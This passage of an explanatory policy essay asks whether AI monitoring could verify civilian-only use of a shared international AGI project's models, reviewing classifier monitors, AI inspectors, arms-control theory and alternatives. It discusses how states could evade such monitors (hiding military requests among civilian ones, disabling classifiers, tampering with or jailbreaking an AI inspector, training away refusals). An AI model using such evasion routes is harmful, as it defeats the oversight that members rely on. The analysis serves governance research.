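# Could AI monitoring verify that a shared international AI project's base models are not used for military purposes?

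## What a shared project is and what would have to be checked

Several governments own and oversee a shared AI project together, pooling money, computing power and staff to build models that few of them could build alone. They may want to agree on a civilian-use rule, a promise not to use the shared models for military purposes. A government that distrusts its partners will want to check that they keep the promise. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, suggests that "AI might enable robust monitoring and oversight" so that no one puts the project's base models to military use.

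MacAskill and Hadshar give the idea one sentence, in a passage on why military applications make a shared project harder to set up. Advanced AI could help with intelligence analysis, cyber attack and defence, drone control and weapons research, so the United States might hesitate to share it, or might be legally barred from doing so. They introduce the monitoring idea as "possible (though far from certain)", and don't say who would run the monitor, on whose computers, or what it would look for. Their firmer answer to the military problem is to keep the membership small, perhaps to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Allies that close would have little need for a monitor. It would matter most in a wider project, which would also include the states with the most reason to deceive it.

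### The proposal behind the question

The proposed project is an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid for what they used, and in return they got satellite service, a share of the proceeds and access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and contracted the engineering out to other firms. The first satellite went up in 1965, coverage was global by 1969, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. In an AI version, governments would likewise own the project and companies would build it.

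Intelsat had no clear division between civilian and military traffic that a shared AI project could copy. According to Forethought, the US Department of Defense wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified communication, and armed forces built their own systems for the rest.

MacAskill returned to the plan in January 2026 with Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note shared as work in progress. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, which has no civilian-use rule. Members would need approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and would accept oversight to verify that such models cannot do much to automate AI research. This oversight covers training and little of what anyone later does with a finished model. The draft's closest thing to a limit on military use is a commitment to non-member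 countries in good standing that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. A member could plan its air defences with the shared model without breaking either promise.

Governments have begun to pool some resources for AI. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the lab starts with more than €1 billion, private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab is a public-private venture for long-term research and much more modest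 than an Intelsat for AGI, but it shows that states will share inputs such as chip time.

### The model and what people make from it

MacAskill and Hadshar do not define "base model". Engineers often use the term for a model that has finished its first, very large training run but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. For a shared project, it is more useful to apply the term broadly, to the general-purpose model that the project builds and from which members and companies make their own versions.

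A base model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers set during training and stored in a file. Anyone with a usable copy of the file and enough chips can run the model or change it. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as labelled satellite images. A developer can also train a separate model on the base model's answers, without access to the original weights. Both methods produce a derived model. If a civilian-use rule covered only the base model, an army could fine-tune it and use the result under another name.

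Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. The people making the requests do not need to have the model's weights. Commercial suppliers mostly sell access through an application programming interface (API), which carries a customer's requests to the supplier's computers and returns the answers.

The US government already has a category for models with military potential, the "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition used by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, a model can qualify because it could make chemical or biological weapons much easier for non-experts to produce, or could enable powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It qualifies even if the supplier has added safeguards against those uses. The category is based on capability, so a model can belong to it even if people use it only for civilian purposes. A capable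 general-purpose model will be able to do many things an army would want, so examining the model itself reveals very little about whether people are following a civilian-use rule. An inspector has to look at inference and at what people train from the model afterwards.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The sentence that raised the question uses the phrase "monitoring and oversight", and writers on AI treaties use such words loosely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, including monitoring and reporting. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates monitoring, verification and enforcement when it sorts twenty tools for governing AI at the point of use. These narrower terms are useful for a civilian-use rule.

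Monitoring means having software or people observe how a model is used. Verification gives other states good reason to believe that the inspected state is keeping its pledge, even if they distrust it. Enforcement stops or penalises violations. If a ministry honestly logged every request it made, its use would be monitored but not verified, because the other members would have only its word that the log was complete and accurate. If the project cut off a member on suspicion alone, that would be enforcement without verification, and some other members would probably leave.

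The obvious comparison is with nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the agency's methods to find ones that could be adapted for AI governance.

Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. As an example of partial verification, they describe a foolproof system that covers 80 per cent of a state's AI hardware. Whether the remaining 20 per cent matters depends on why the states made the agreement. It could matter a lot for a rule against military use, because a state that wanted to hide military work would do it on the hardware the system doesn't cover.

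Verification also risks exposing secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group behind the study by Harack and colleagues, says that a scheme that is reasonable for aggregate road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. Transport is therefore among the easiest cases to inspect, which makes it a good one to start with.

### Three ways for a member to use the model

Suppose a transport ministry uses the shared model to plan freight, asking it which bridges can bear which loads, where lorries can refuel and how quickly a port can clear its containers. What an inspector could see of this use depends on where the model runs and who controls the machine.

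Under project hosting, the project runs the model in its own data centres and the ministry sends requests through an API. Because all the text passes through the project's computers, an inspector with access to the logs could read the bridge tables the ministry uploaded and the schedule it got back, and see which account was used and when. The inspector could also follow the sequence of requests, and might learn more from it than from any single request. But the inspector could not see who at the ministry typed the requests or where the schedule went afterwards, and a plan for moving sixty-tonne loads by road to the eastern border is useful to both a crane-hire company and a tank brigade.

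The ministry may well refuse to send its bridge data abroad. Member hosting would avoid this by running the model on the member's territory, on hardware that the project controls. The machine could in principle keep the same full logs, but a state that insisted on hosting to keep its data at home is unlikely to agree to export them. The inspector would more probably receive counts of all requests and of those that an automatic filter flagged, along with an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the model and monitoring software it was running. How far the inspector can trust the attestation depends on the physical security of the site. The host state supplies the power, network cables and guards, and Harack and colleagues warn that physical access might let a state extract protected data or add code that changes how a system behaves. MacAskill's 2026 plan would spread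 the project's data centres across the founding members' territory, with half of them in the United States, and give the leaders of every founding member access to shut-off switches.

The last possibility is that the ministry receives the weights. The inspector would then see only the transfer and whatever the ministry chose to show afterwards. The ministry might produce a log showing only freight queries, but a second copy held by a defence ministry would not appear in that log, nor would a version that army engineers had fine-tuned to plan supply lines. Forethought's draft treaty makes the release of weights a major decision requiring a two-thirds majority. Publishing them would let anyone, ally or rival, use the model without the inspector seeing. The European lab has promised to be open and to work on the basis of open science, which could, but need not, include publishing weights.

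The arrangements also differ in whether they pool resources or transfer them. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify that nobody misuses pooled resources, because a joint institution tends by design to give its members enough information. For transfers, the limit is the risk of misuse downstream, and they expect better technology to bring only marginal improvement over the next few years. A shared project that hosts its own model is mostly pooling resources, but once it gives out the weights it is transferring them, even if its founding treaty calls this pooling.

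Ansari draws a similar distinction based on the adversary's role. If the project hosts the model, a member state is a user. If the state holds the weights, it becomes the deployer, the party that runs the model, and can also be the fine-tuner. Fifteen of Ansari's twenty tools rest on technology that commercial providers already use, but they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate capability. None is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five). They cover large commercial services and exclude local copies of openly released models, so if anything they overstate how well the tools would work when a member holds the weights. Even when the project hosts the model, a well-resourced state would be a more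 capable user than those fifteen tools can handle.

### What a check would have to establish

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give two conditions for verifying anything about inference, such as whether someone is using a model to make weapons. The inspecting body must know of every running copy of the model, and the intended oversight must be working on every copy it knows of. They think the most promising way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights in a few closely watched places. For the second, they suggest inference classifiers, small AI models that read requests and answers and mark them as permitted or not. They caution that it may be difficult to verify that a classifier is running properly when the state operating it wants to cheat.

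The third condition for a civilian-use rule is that overseers must be able to recognise military use. Violations are easier to recognise when a rule sets a numerical limit. If a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, counting the operations may be hard to arrange, but it is clear what count would break the rule. Military use can't be defined by a number in this way. Technical work on verification often sets aside the question of how to recognise it, reasonably enough, to solve other problems. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that a state can later show that the work it declared accounts for all of the traffic. If the method succeeds, the inspecting body learns that the cluster did no undeclared computing. The paper expressly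 leaves open which kinds of work a treaty should allow and whether the declared work complies.

In the freight example, each condition can fail while the other two hold. The defence ministry may be running an undeclared copy. The inspecting body may know of that copy, but someone may have switched off its classifier. Or the body may know of every copy and every classifier may be running, but the request about sixty-tonne loads gets through because it looks like a request about cranes. Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another, since a state that intends to cheat will choose the least guarded route.

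The main difficulty depends on the arrangement. If the project hosts the models and no copy leaks, it holds all the weights and runs the monitor itself, so most of the difficulty is in recognizing military use. If the hardware is on a member's territory, much of the difficulty shifts to confirming that the monitor is really running. If members hold the weights, the difficulty begins with the first condition, because even a classifier that made no mistakes would cover only the copies a state chose to declare.

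## The case that AI monitoring could verify civilian use

Forethought gives no argument for its sentence on monitoring, but researchers who work on AI treaties have supplied most of the pieces of one. Put together as its defenders would put it, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI monitor can read every request that users send to the shared model. Human inspectors cannot.
2. An AI inspector can examine secret material and release only a verdict, so a state can show that it complies without handing its secrets to rivals.
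3. Serious military use takes many requests, so a monitor that misses most of them may still catch one.
4. A shared project that hosts its own model already holds the weights and the records of use, so inspectors don't have to go looking for them.

If all this is right, the members could agree on a civilian-use rule, and each would have good reason to believe the others were keeping it.

### Reading every request

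If one member state sent the shared model ten million requests a day, the inspecting body would need more than 20,000 people to read that member's traffic alone, assuming each inspector spent a minute per request and worked an eight-hour day. AI companies already run software filters alongside their chatbots to look for prohibited content in questions and answers, and Scher and Thiergart model their inference classifier on these filters. They think a classifier could do the job well for less than a tenth of the cost of running the model it monitors, and that a version fit for a treaty would take one to two years to develop.

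Harack and colleagues describe automated tests, some of them AI-powered, that every request must pass. These tests could cover the user's input, the model's output and even its internal workings. Because the tests have to keep up with the traffic, they can't spend long on any one request, so inspectors could then run slower, more resource-intensive checks on a random sample. The inspected state would first commit to its records by handing over short codes computed from them. Only then would the inspecting body choose which records to open, so the state could not alter records after learning which ones would be read.

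AI could also help with other parts of an inspection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that trusted models could review security-camera footage from data centres, and they count this extra capacity for review as a benefit separate from secrecy. Harack and colleagues doubt that a human assessor would notice anything the software had missed in the largest files, such as a complete set of training data.

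### An inspector whose memory can be wiped

A state may refuse to let foreigners read its requests even when it is complying. Its transport ministry's freight queries, for example, could reveal which bridges would carry a tank. A few human assessors could read the requests in a sealed facility and report only whether the requests comply, but they would still know what they had read. Harack and colleagues consider barring assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. At the extreme, assessors might live and work in isolation for years, which the study considers unworkable in most cases. An AI inspector would not need these restrictions, because engineers can wipe a computer's memory and prove that they did.

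Scher and Thiergart call the general idea "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system does a substantial amount of work with sensitive data and then outputs only a non-sensitive result. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart use the term loosely for any arrangement that aims for this property, so it does not imply a mathematical guarantee.

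The main example is an "evaluations bot", an AI system that two states would design together to test both states' models. To test a foreign model properly, an evaluator may need to run repeated experiments on it and retrain it, with direct access to the weights. Few governments would allow another government's employee to do that. Each state would follow the bot's design closely enough to satisfy itself that the bot was competent and had no hidden function for leaking secrets. The bot would then run its tests in a data centre that both states trusted.

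A civilian-use inspector could follow the same pattern as that bot, although it would have to examine what people do with models rather than the models themselves. In the freight example, the inspector would read the ministry's full log, including the bridge tables, follow the requests in order and compare them with the ministry's declared civilian work. It would tell the other members only whether the log fits the rule, and engineers would then erase everything else.

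A classifier could offer similar protection from day to day. Scher and Thiergart sketch a scheme in which one state writes the classifier and another has to run it. The second state can confirm that only a label, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", goes back to the first. It cannot see how the classifier works or how it labelled any particular request, which makes it harder to learn what wording gets through. A multinational committee could use computers with no outside connection to review the requests marked "not permitted".

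In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of AI-powered zero-knowledge work as medium and put it one to four years away, between late 2025 and late 2028. This rough estimate covers the whole category, including the evaluations bot, and depends on the systems being competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

Each of these conditions would matter for a civilian-use inspector. An incompetent inspector might mistake a tank brigade's movement plan for ordinary haulage. An inspector that one member had secretly tampered with might leak the bridge tables, or clear that member regardless of what the log contained. The inspector would also need to resist jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make a model ignore its instructions), which are a particular worry here because the inspected state writes the text that the inspector reads. The conditions can also conflict. Scher and Thiergart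 warn that a model capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the two researchers wrote their study, returned to the idea in March 2026. According to MIRI's *Summary*, AI could classify computing work or run evaluations without leaking sensitive data "with the right capabilities and scaffolding", meaning the software built around a model. This restates the 2024 proposal without adding a new test of it. MIRI also says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Growing capabilities make the competence condition easier to meet, but the lag in testing makes the trust condition harder to meet, because the states would have to evaluate the AI inspector before relying on it.

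### Many chances to catch a violation

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty monitor may be able to tolerate a classifier with low sensitivity, meaning one that flags only a small share of violating requests. An effective violation will probably take many requests, and finding even one of them would expose a substantial breach of the treaty, with significant consequences for the state responsible.

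An army that used the shared model to run its supply lines would query it every day about fuel, spare parts and routes, and again whenever a road closed or a unit moved. Each request would give the monitor another chance to detect military use, even if that chance were small. A government considering cheating would have to count on months of these requests going unnoticed. If the classifier's decisions were hidden from the government, it also could not easily test beforehand which requests would escape detection.

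This reasoning suits routine military work better than rare and decisive tasks. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large proportion of all use closely. A defender of AI monitoring can reply that a machine is well suited to this because it can read everything. But with only a handful of requests to catch, the monitor would have fewer chances than it gets with routine work, so it would have to be good at recognising each one.

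### A project that already holds the model

A shared project that hosts its own model can skip most of the search for running copies, because it keeps the weights, issues the accounts and stores the logs. Scher and Thiergart rate keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them, or a few others, as medium feasibility within one to five years. They call this "otherwise straightforward" once security is very good, including against insiders from the host country.

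Pooling has other advantages for an inspector. Once a state has committed chips to the shared project, it can't easily take them back for its own work, and Harack and colleagues note that this can make claims about the state's remaining resources easier to verify. They also envisage rules that allow only specific users to make sensitive queries, and a project that issues the accounts is well placed to apply them. A member would accept monitoring as a condition of access, as a company accepts a supplier's terms of service, whereas two rivals would have to negotiate the same intrusion into data centres they already own.

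There is some precedent for pooling resources that matter to national security. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put two industries essential to war under a common authority. They think most earlier pooling agreements had lower stakes.

### How far the experts' verdicts go

Harack and colleagues rated how verifiable several kinds of agreement would be if states implemented them at once, as of July 2025, and how verifiable they would be after five years of serious effort. Three of the ratings bear on a shared project:

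| Agreement | Verifiable in July 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The second row applies to a civilian-use rule for a hosted model in a shared project, so the answer is "no" at present and "yes" only after the effort. That row comes from Harack and colleagues' analysis of regulation, where they refer readers for rules on how people use AI inside a pooled project. The top row covers the misuse of common resources in general.

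The "yes" is stronger than it may look, because the researchers made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work in detail. A method that could work under those conditions should also work for a civilian body such as a transport ministry. But the "yes" depends on governments paying for things that don't yet exist at scale, including special verification hardware and a data centre that rival states have checked together. It also applies only to AI use inside the data centre. As the third row shows, if a member puts a derived model into a drone, the prospects for checking what it does remain poor.

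Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but are vaguer about the date. They find that states could "eventually" verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, using six largely independent layers of checks. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they outlined a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

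"Large-scale" here means using thousands of high-end chips for several months. A few staff officers asking the shared model about fuel and roads would use a tiny fraction of that. Baker and colleagues think two of their six layers might also work for small-scale use of a leading model, but their main conclusion does not cover such use.

They also consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data or code. Data includes users' requests and the model's answers, so a ban on certain content would qualify. Their example of a military limit is a restriction on leading models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. They leave to others the problem of writing technical rules that achieve a political aim.

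None of these researchers shows that an inspector can verify the purpose of a use, and two of the studies give examples of why purpose is harder to check than content. Harack and colleagues point out that a security tester who wants to repair a software flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it might send identical requests. Scher and Thiergart expect a rule against all cybersecurity content to be easier to enforce than one against content used for offensive cyber operations. The broader rule would also stop a hospital from using the shared model to secure its network.

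## The case that it could not, and the alternatives

A sceptic can argue that an AI inspector could miss military use even if it read every request, knew the subject as well as any staff officer and leaked nothing. On this view, whether a use is military depends on who acts on the answer and what they do with it, and neither fact has to appear in anything the inspector reads.

### What the requests leave out

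If the crane-hire company and the tank brigade send the same request for a route that can take a sixty-tonne vehicle, a classifier that has only the text must give both the same label. If it permits both, it misses the military use, and if it flags both, the crane company can't work. A more capable classifier would do no better, because the requests are identical. The same problem arises with the security tester and the criminal whom Harack and colleagues describe.

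A defender of monitoring would propose giving the monitor more context, such as the account that sent the request, the requests that came before it and the ministry's declared work. That would help against a careless user, but a government that wants to cheat controls most of this context. It can send the brigade's question from the transport ministry's account, among thousands of honest ones. The government may not even need to plan a deception. The ministry could draw up a freight plan in good faith, and the general staff could ask for a copy later, after the monitor had correctly passed every request.

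Harack and colleagues judge that it is generally harder to govern how people use models than how developers build them. People use models in many settings and on many kinds of equipment, and checking use requires seeing far more private or security-sensitive material. Most current methods for confirming that a particular model produced a particular answer also take many times longer than producing the answer. Their study emphasizes controlling which models states can create, whereas a civilian-use rule governs how people use models that already exist.

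### Showing that something is not happening

A state can easily prove that it has a capability. Harack and colleagues note that the established way to prove you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Proving an absence takes much more evidence. A government can convincingly account for what one team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing something else.

A log full of freight queries can't prove that a participant doesn't use the shared model for military purposes, because that would require showing that no military use occurred.

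Arms inspectors cope with this by asking states to declare their sites and using intelligence to look for undeclared ones. They can also count a scarce resource. Suppose a state owns 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000. Any hidden work then has to fit on the remaining 5,000, unless the state has also made chips in secret. That limit would be reassuring if the rule banned giant training runs, but it is much less so for a rule against military use, because a model running on 5,000 chips could answer a great many questions from staff officers.

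### Why an honest state might refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that are useful in a war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often save money and be no less safe if they agreed to limit their arms. Such agreements are usually said to be rare because each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, since a state could end that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

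In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other offers it better terms for not doing so. If there are no inspections and the only monitoring is by spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance that a round of arming succeeds (λ) times the gain from being newly armed (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left-hand side is what a cheat stands to lose. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ discounts the future. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone can see the result, or because it fails and the other side detects it anyway (with probability τ).

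With made-up values of λ = 0.1, G = 50, S = 10 and k = 1, and ignoring the discount, the temptation is 4 and the deal holds if τ is at least one third. Detection therefore need not be close to certain, so a monitor that misses a lot could still be good enough.

Inspections raise τ, but in the model they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war and worsen the inspected state's. If this shift is large enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Under some conditions, no level of inspection reveals enough for one side while being safe enough for the other.

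Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept general limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where inspections would reveal little.

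Armed forces would find it hard to prove that they were obeying a civilian-use rule. An army that obeys the rule sends no requests to the shared model, so it has no logs to hand over. To show that it has no copy of the model, it would have to let the inspector look at the computers it uses for other work. Even listing where those computers are could be too much to ask. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces which regard AI chips as a crucial part of their power will not want a rival to know where all their chips are.

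### Where AI falls among military technologies

Almost every military technology has civilian relatives, yet states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means that inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation, and high integration means that a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. The researchers examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and found this pattern:

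| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

"Dual Use Deception", by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, describes a "dead zone" for arms control. It contains technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it is so isolated that an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

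Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how developers make it, how users deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Civilian and military uses of a shared base model are hard to tell apart by nearly all of these criteria. The transport ministry and the army would run the same file from the same training run, and a civilian use could become a military one in the time it takes to type a question. Only deployment could look different, if the army ran the model only on its own machines.

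The same two researchers put AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because they expect effective checks on general-purpose models to expose the models' algorithms, training data and planned uses. They think the harm to security from this exposure would "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint.

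"Inevitably" is too strong. The 24 cases are weapons and weapon platforms, but the chapter treats AI as a general technology that improves many weapons, so placing AI in the dead zone extends the theory beyond the cases it was tested on. The argument also assumes that inspectors retain what they see. If an AI inspector could report only a verdict, high integration would matter less, and AI's position in the theory would be closer to that of nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors still find it hard to tell military from civilian uses, but states let them look closely enough to try. The chapter mentions technical work on inspection that reports just a verdict only in a footnote.

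Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

### Data centres and weapons

Some of the writers most hopeful about verification in data centres are among the least hopeful about verifying weapons. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that a state could one day credibly prove that its civilian computers are doing civilian work. This would require stronger protection for secret data than today's commercial hardware offers, because a determined attack by the United States or China might break the current protection. The suggestion also covers only computers that the state has declared civilian, so checking them would not show whether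 the army had a copy of the model on other machines.

Harack and colleagues reach their low rating for AI-enabled weapons after considering what a state might try to prove about a drone. It could show that the drone's AI has no access to the trigger, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. But an inspector would need to see the design to check either claim, and nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. The state could show that the drone carries an approved model, but it could install a different one the day after the inspection. Or it could keep sealed logs of how it used the drone and open them years later. That would need no speculative technology, but someone would have to judge the logs without learning how the army fights.

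### Alternatives to monitoring

**Admitting only close allies**, such as the Five Eyes, is Forethought's preferred answer. This would replace inspection with existing trust, but it would do little for relations with states outside the project. Forethought notes that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, and that wide representation matters more if the project's institutions last a very long time. The Five Eyes also leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, which Forethought describes as currently irreplaceable in the supply of AI chips. Both governments could reasonably ask what they would get in return for cooperating with a project they cannot join.

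**One alternative is to give full access to only a few founders.** A wider group could join later on more limited terms, perhaps sending requests to a hosted model without receiving the weights. This keeps the most sensitive technology among governments that trust each other, and most of the inspection falls on members who can only use the hosted model. Those members would have to accept rules that might not bind the founders' militaries. If the terms were bad enough, they could build a rival system, as the Soviet Union did in 1971 when it launched Intersputnik to compete with Intelsat. Intersputnik stayed small, but a rival AI project backed by China might grow large.

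**Armed forces could build their own systems.** This is roughly what happened with satellites, and it would let the shared project stay civilian without any army having to disarm. But governments would pay for much of the work twice, and military competition would continue outside the project. Separation can also hold back the civilian side, as when US arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

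In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose making the separation visible through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or stay on isolated networks. They point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets stood on open launch pads. This happened because armies wanted missiles that would survive an attack and space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, not because of a treaty.

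A state could leave out a watermark more easily than a silo. A watermark would identify a system as military, but a cheat would leave it off, so an unmarked system would not necessarily be civilian. The cartel would therefore audit military AI systems, which Harack and colleagues expect states to resist. According to the chapter in Kreps and colleagues, it is also necessary that any secret lead be short and worth little, that no state gain a decisive advantage by reaching AGI first, and that the rules not expose companies' private information. If one of these conditions fails, cheating may be too rewarding for anyone to sign.

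**Allow military use, within shared limits.** Forethought's draft treaty limits the training of large models and leaves most later uses unrestricted. Harack and colleagues give a general reason to prefer such limits: agreements tend to hold up better when they govern sources of power, such as coal and steel, than when they govern weapons such as tanks. Inspectors could count chips and computing operations without guessing at anyone's purpose. The drawback is that every member helps to arm the others. Some governments could not defend this at home, and states outside the project would see it as a military alliance. The drawback would be smaller if advanced AI turned out to favour defence over attack, in which case Forethought thinks states might be more willing to share it.

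**Developers could train the model to refuse military uses.** Scher and Thiergart suggest "model behavior specifications", under which developers would build AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement. In 2024 they wrote that this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, after a few years of research and a lot of effort. They think it may be extremely difficult for future systems, much like the general problem of getting advanced AI to behave as its developers intend. The training would apply to every copy of the model, and no logs would have to leave the country.

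Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already work in a similar way. They must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles. But a receiver can measure its own speed, while a model asked about sixty-tonne loads cannot measure the user's intent and would have to judge it from the same words as the classifier. A state that holds the weights could also train the refusal away. Harack and colleagues report some early success in making models that resist such retraining, but they do not know whether the methods would hold against a highly capable adversary.

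**Inspectors could ask the people involved.** The officer who requested the freight plan knows what it was for. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and can verify a wide range of claims. This alternative addresses purpose most directly, because a witness can supply context that the text leaves out. But a witness may also lie, or reveal far more than the inspectors need to know. Harack and colleagues would use such evidence alongside technical checks, not as the sole basis for an agreement.

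**Promise without verification.** The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance, partly because inspectors would have had to gather trade secrets from the civilian biotechnology industry. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers could accept this because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They worried more about chemical weapons, and spent decades working out how to verify a ban before agreeing to one. Most governments would probably worry about advanced AI in a rival's army too.

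### Where the two sides differ

The writers who are most hopeful about data centres accept that identical requests can serve different ends. A sceptic, for their part, can accept that a project that hosts its own model starts with an advantage. They still disagree about the following:

1. **The rule.** Monitoring needs a definition of military use that refers to things an inspector can observe. Sceptics doubt that members could agree on one that still catches what they fear.
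2. **Recognition.** Defenders expect months of requests to give away what a single request conceals. Sceptics expect a government to hide its military requests among honest civilian ones.
3. **Coverage.** Hosting gives the project a complete view of its own copy. It is less clear whether this is enough once members can steal the weights, receive them or train other models on the answers.
4. **Secrecy.** The argument from the dead zone loses much of its force if a machine can inspect secret records and release only a verdict. Both sides would want to know whether such a machine could withstand a great power that has physical access to it.
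5. **Military customers.** A monitor is useful only if the supplier keeps its limits in place when a defence ministry objects. Companies have already faced this test, so here there is some experience to go on.
6. **Consequences.** In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating because the cheat then loses the benefits of the deal. A shared project would need members who are willing to cut off one of their own, possibly the one that hosts the data centres.

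## Whether military use can be defined well enough to check

The members of a shared project may agree to ban military use of its models but disagree about what counts as military use. They could define the ban by who uses the models, what work the models help with, or what that work leads to.

A user rule would exclude armed forces and their contractors, whatever they wanted the model for. An activity rule would exclude certain kinds of work, such as weapon design, targeting and operational planning, no matter who was doing it. An effect rule would exclude anything that adds to a state's military power. The rules often give different answers about the same request:

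| Case | User rule | Activity rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a peacekeeping mission | Barred if soldiers ask, allowed if civilian UN staff do | Allowed, unless the text is a patrol plan | Barred on a strict reading, because the troops can operate better |
| Running an army's payroll | Barred | Allowed | Barred on a strict reading, because it frees money and staff |
| Finding flaws in software | Allowed for a bank, barred for an army's cyber unit | Unclear, because repair and attack start with the same work | Unknown until someone repairs or exploits the flaw |
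| Analysing satellite images | Allowed for a farm ministry, barred for an air force | Allowed for crops, barred for picking targets, unclear for counting lorries | Unknown until someone acts on the results |
| Designing a drone part | Allowed for a civilian manufacturer, barred for a defence contractor | Barred for a bomb release, allowed for an ordinary rotor blade | Unknown until someone buys the drone |

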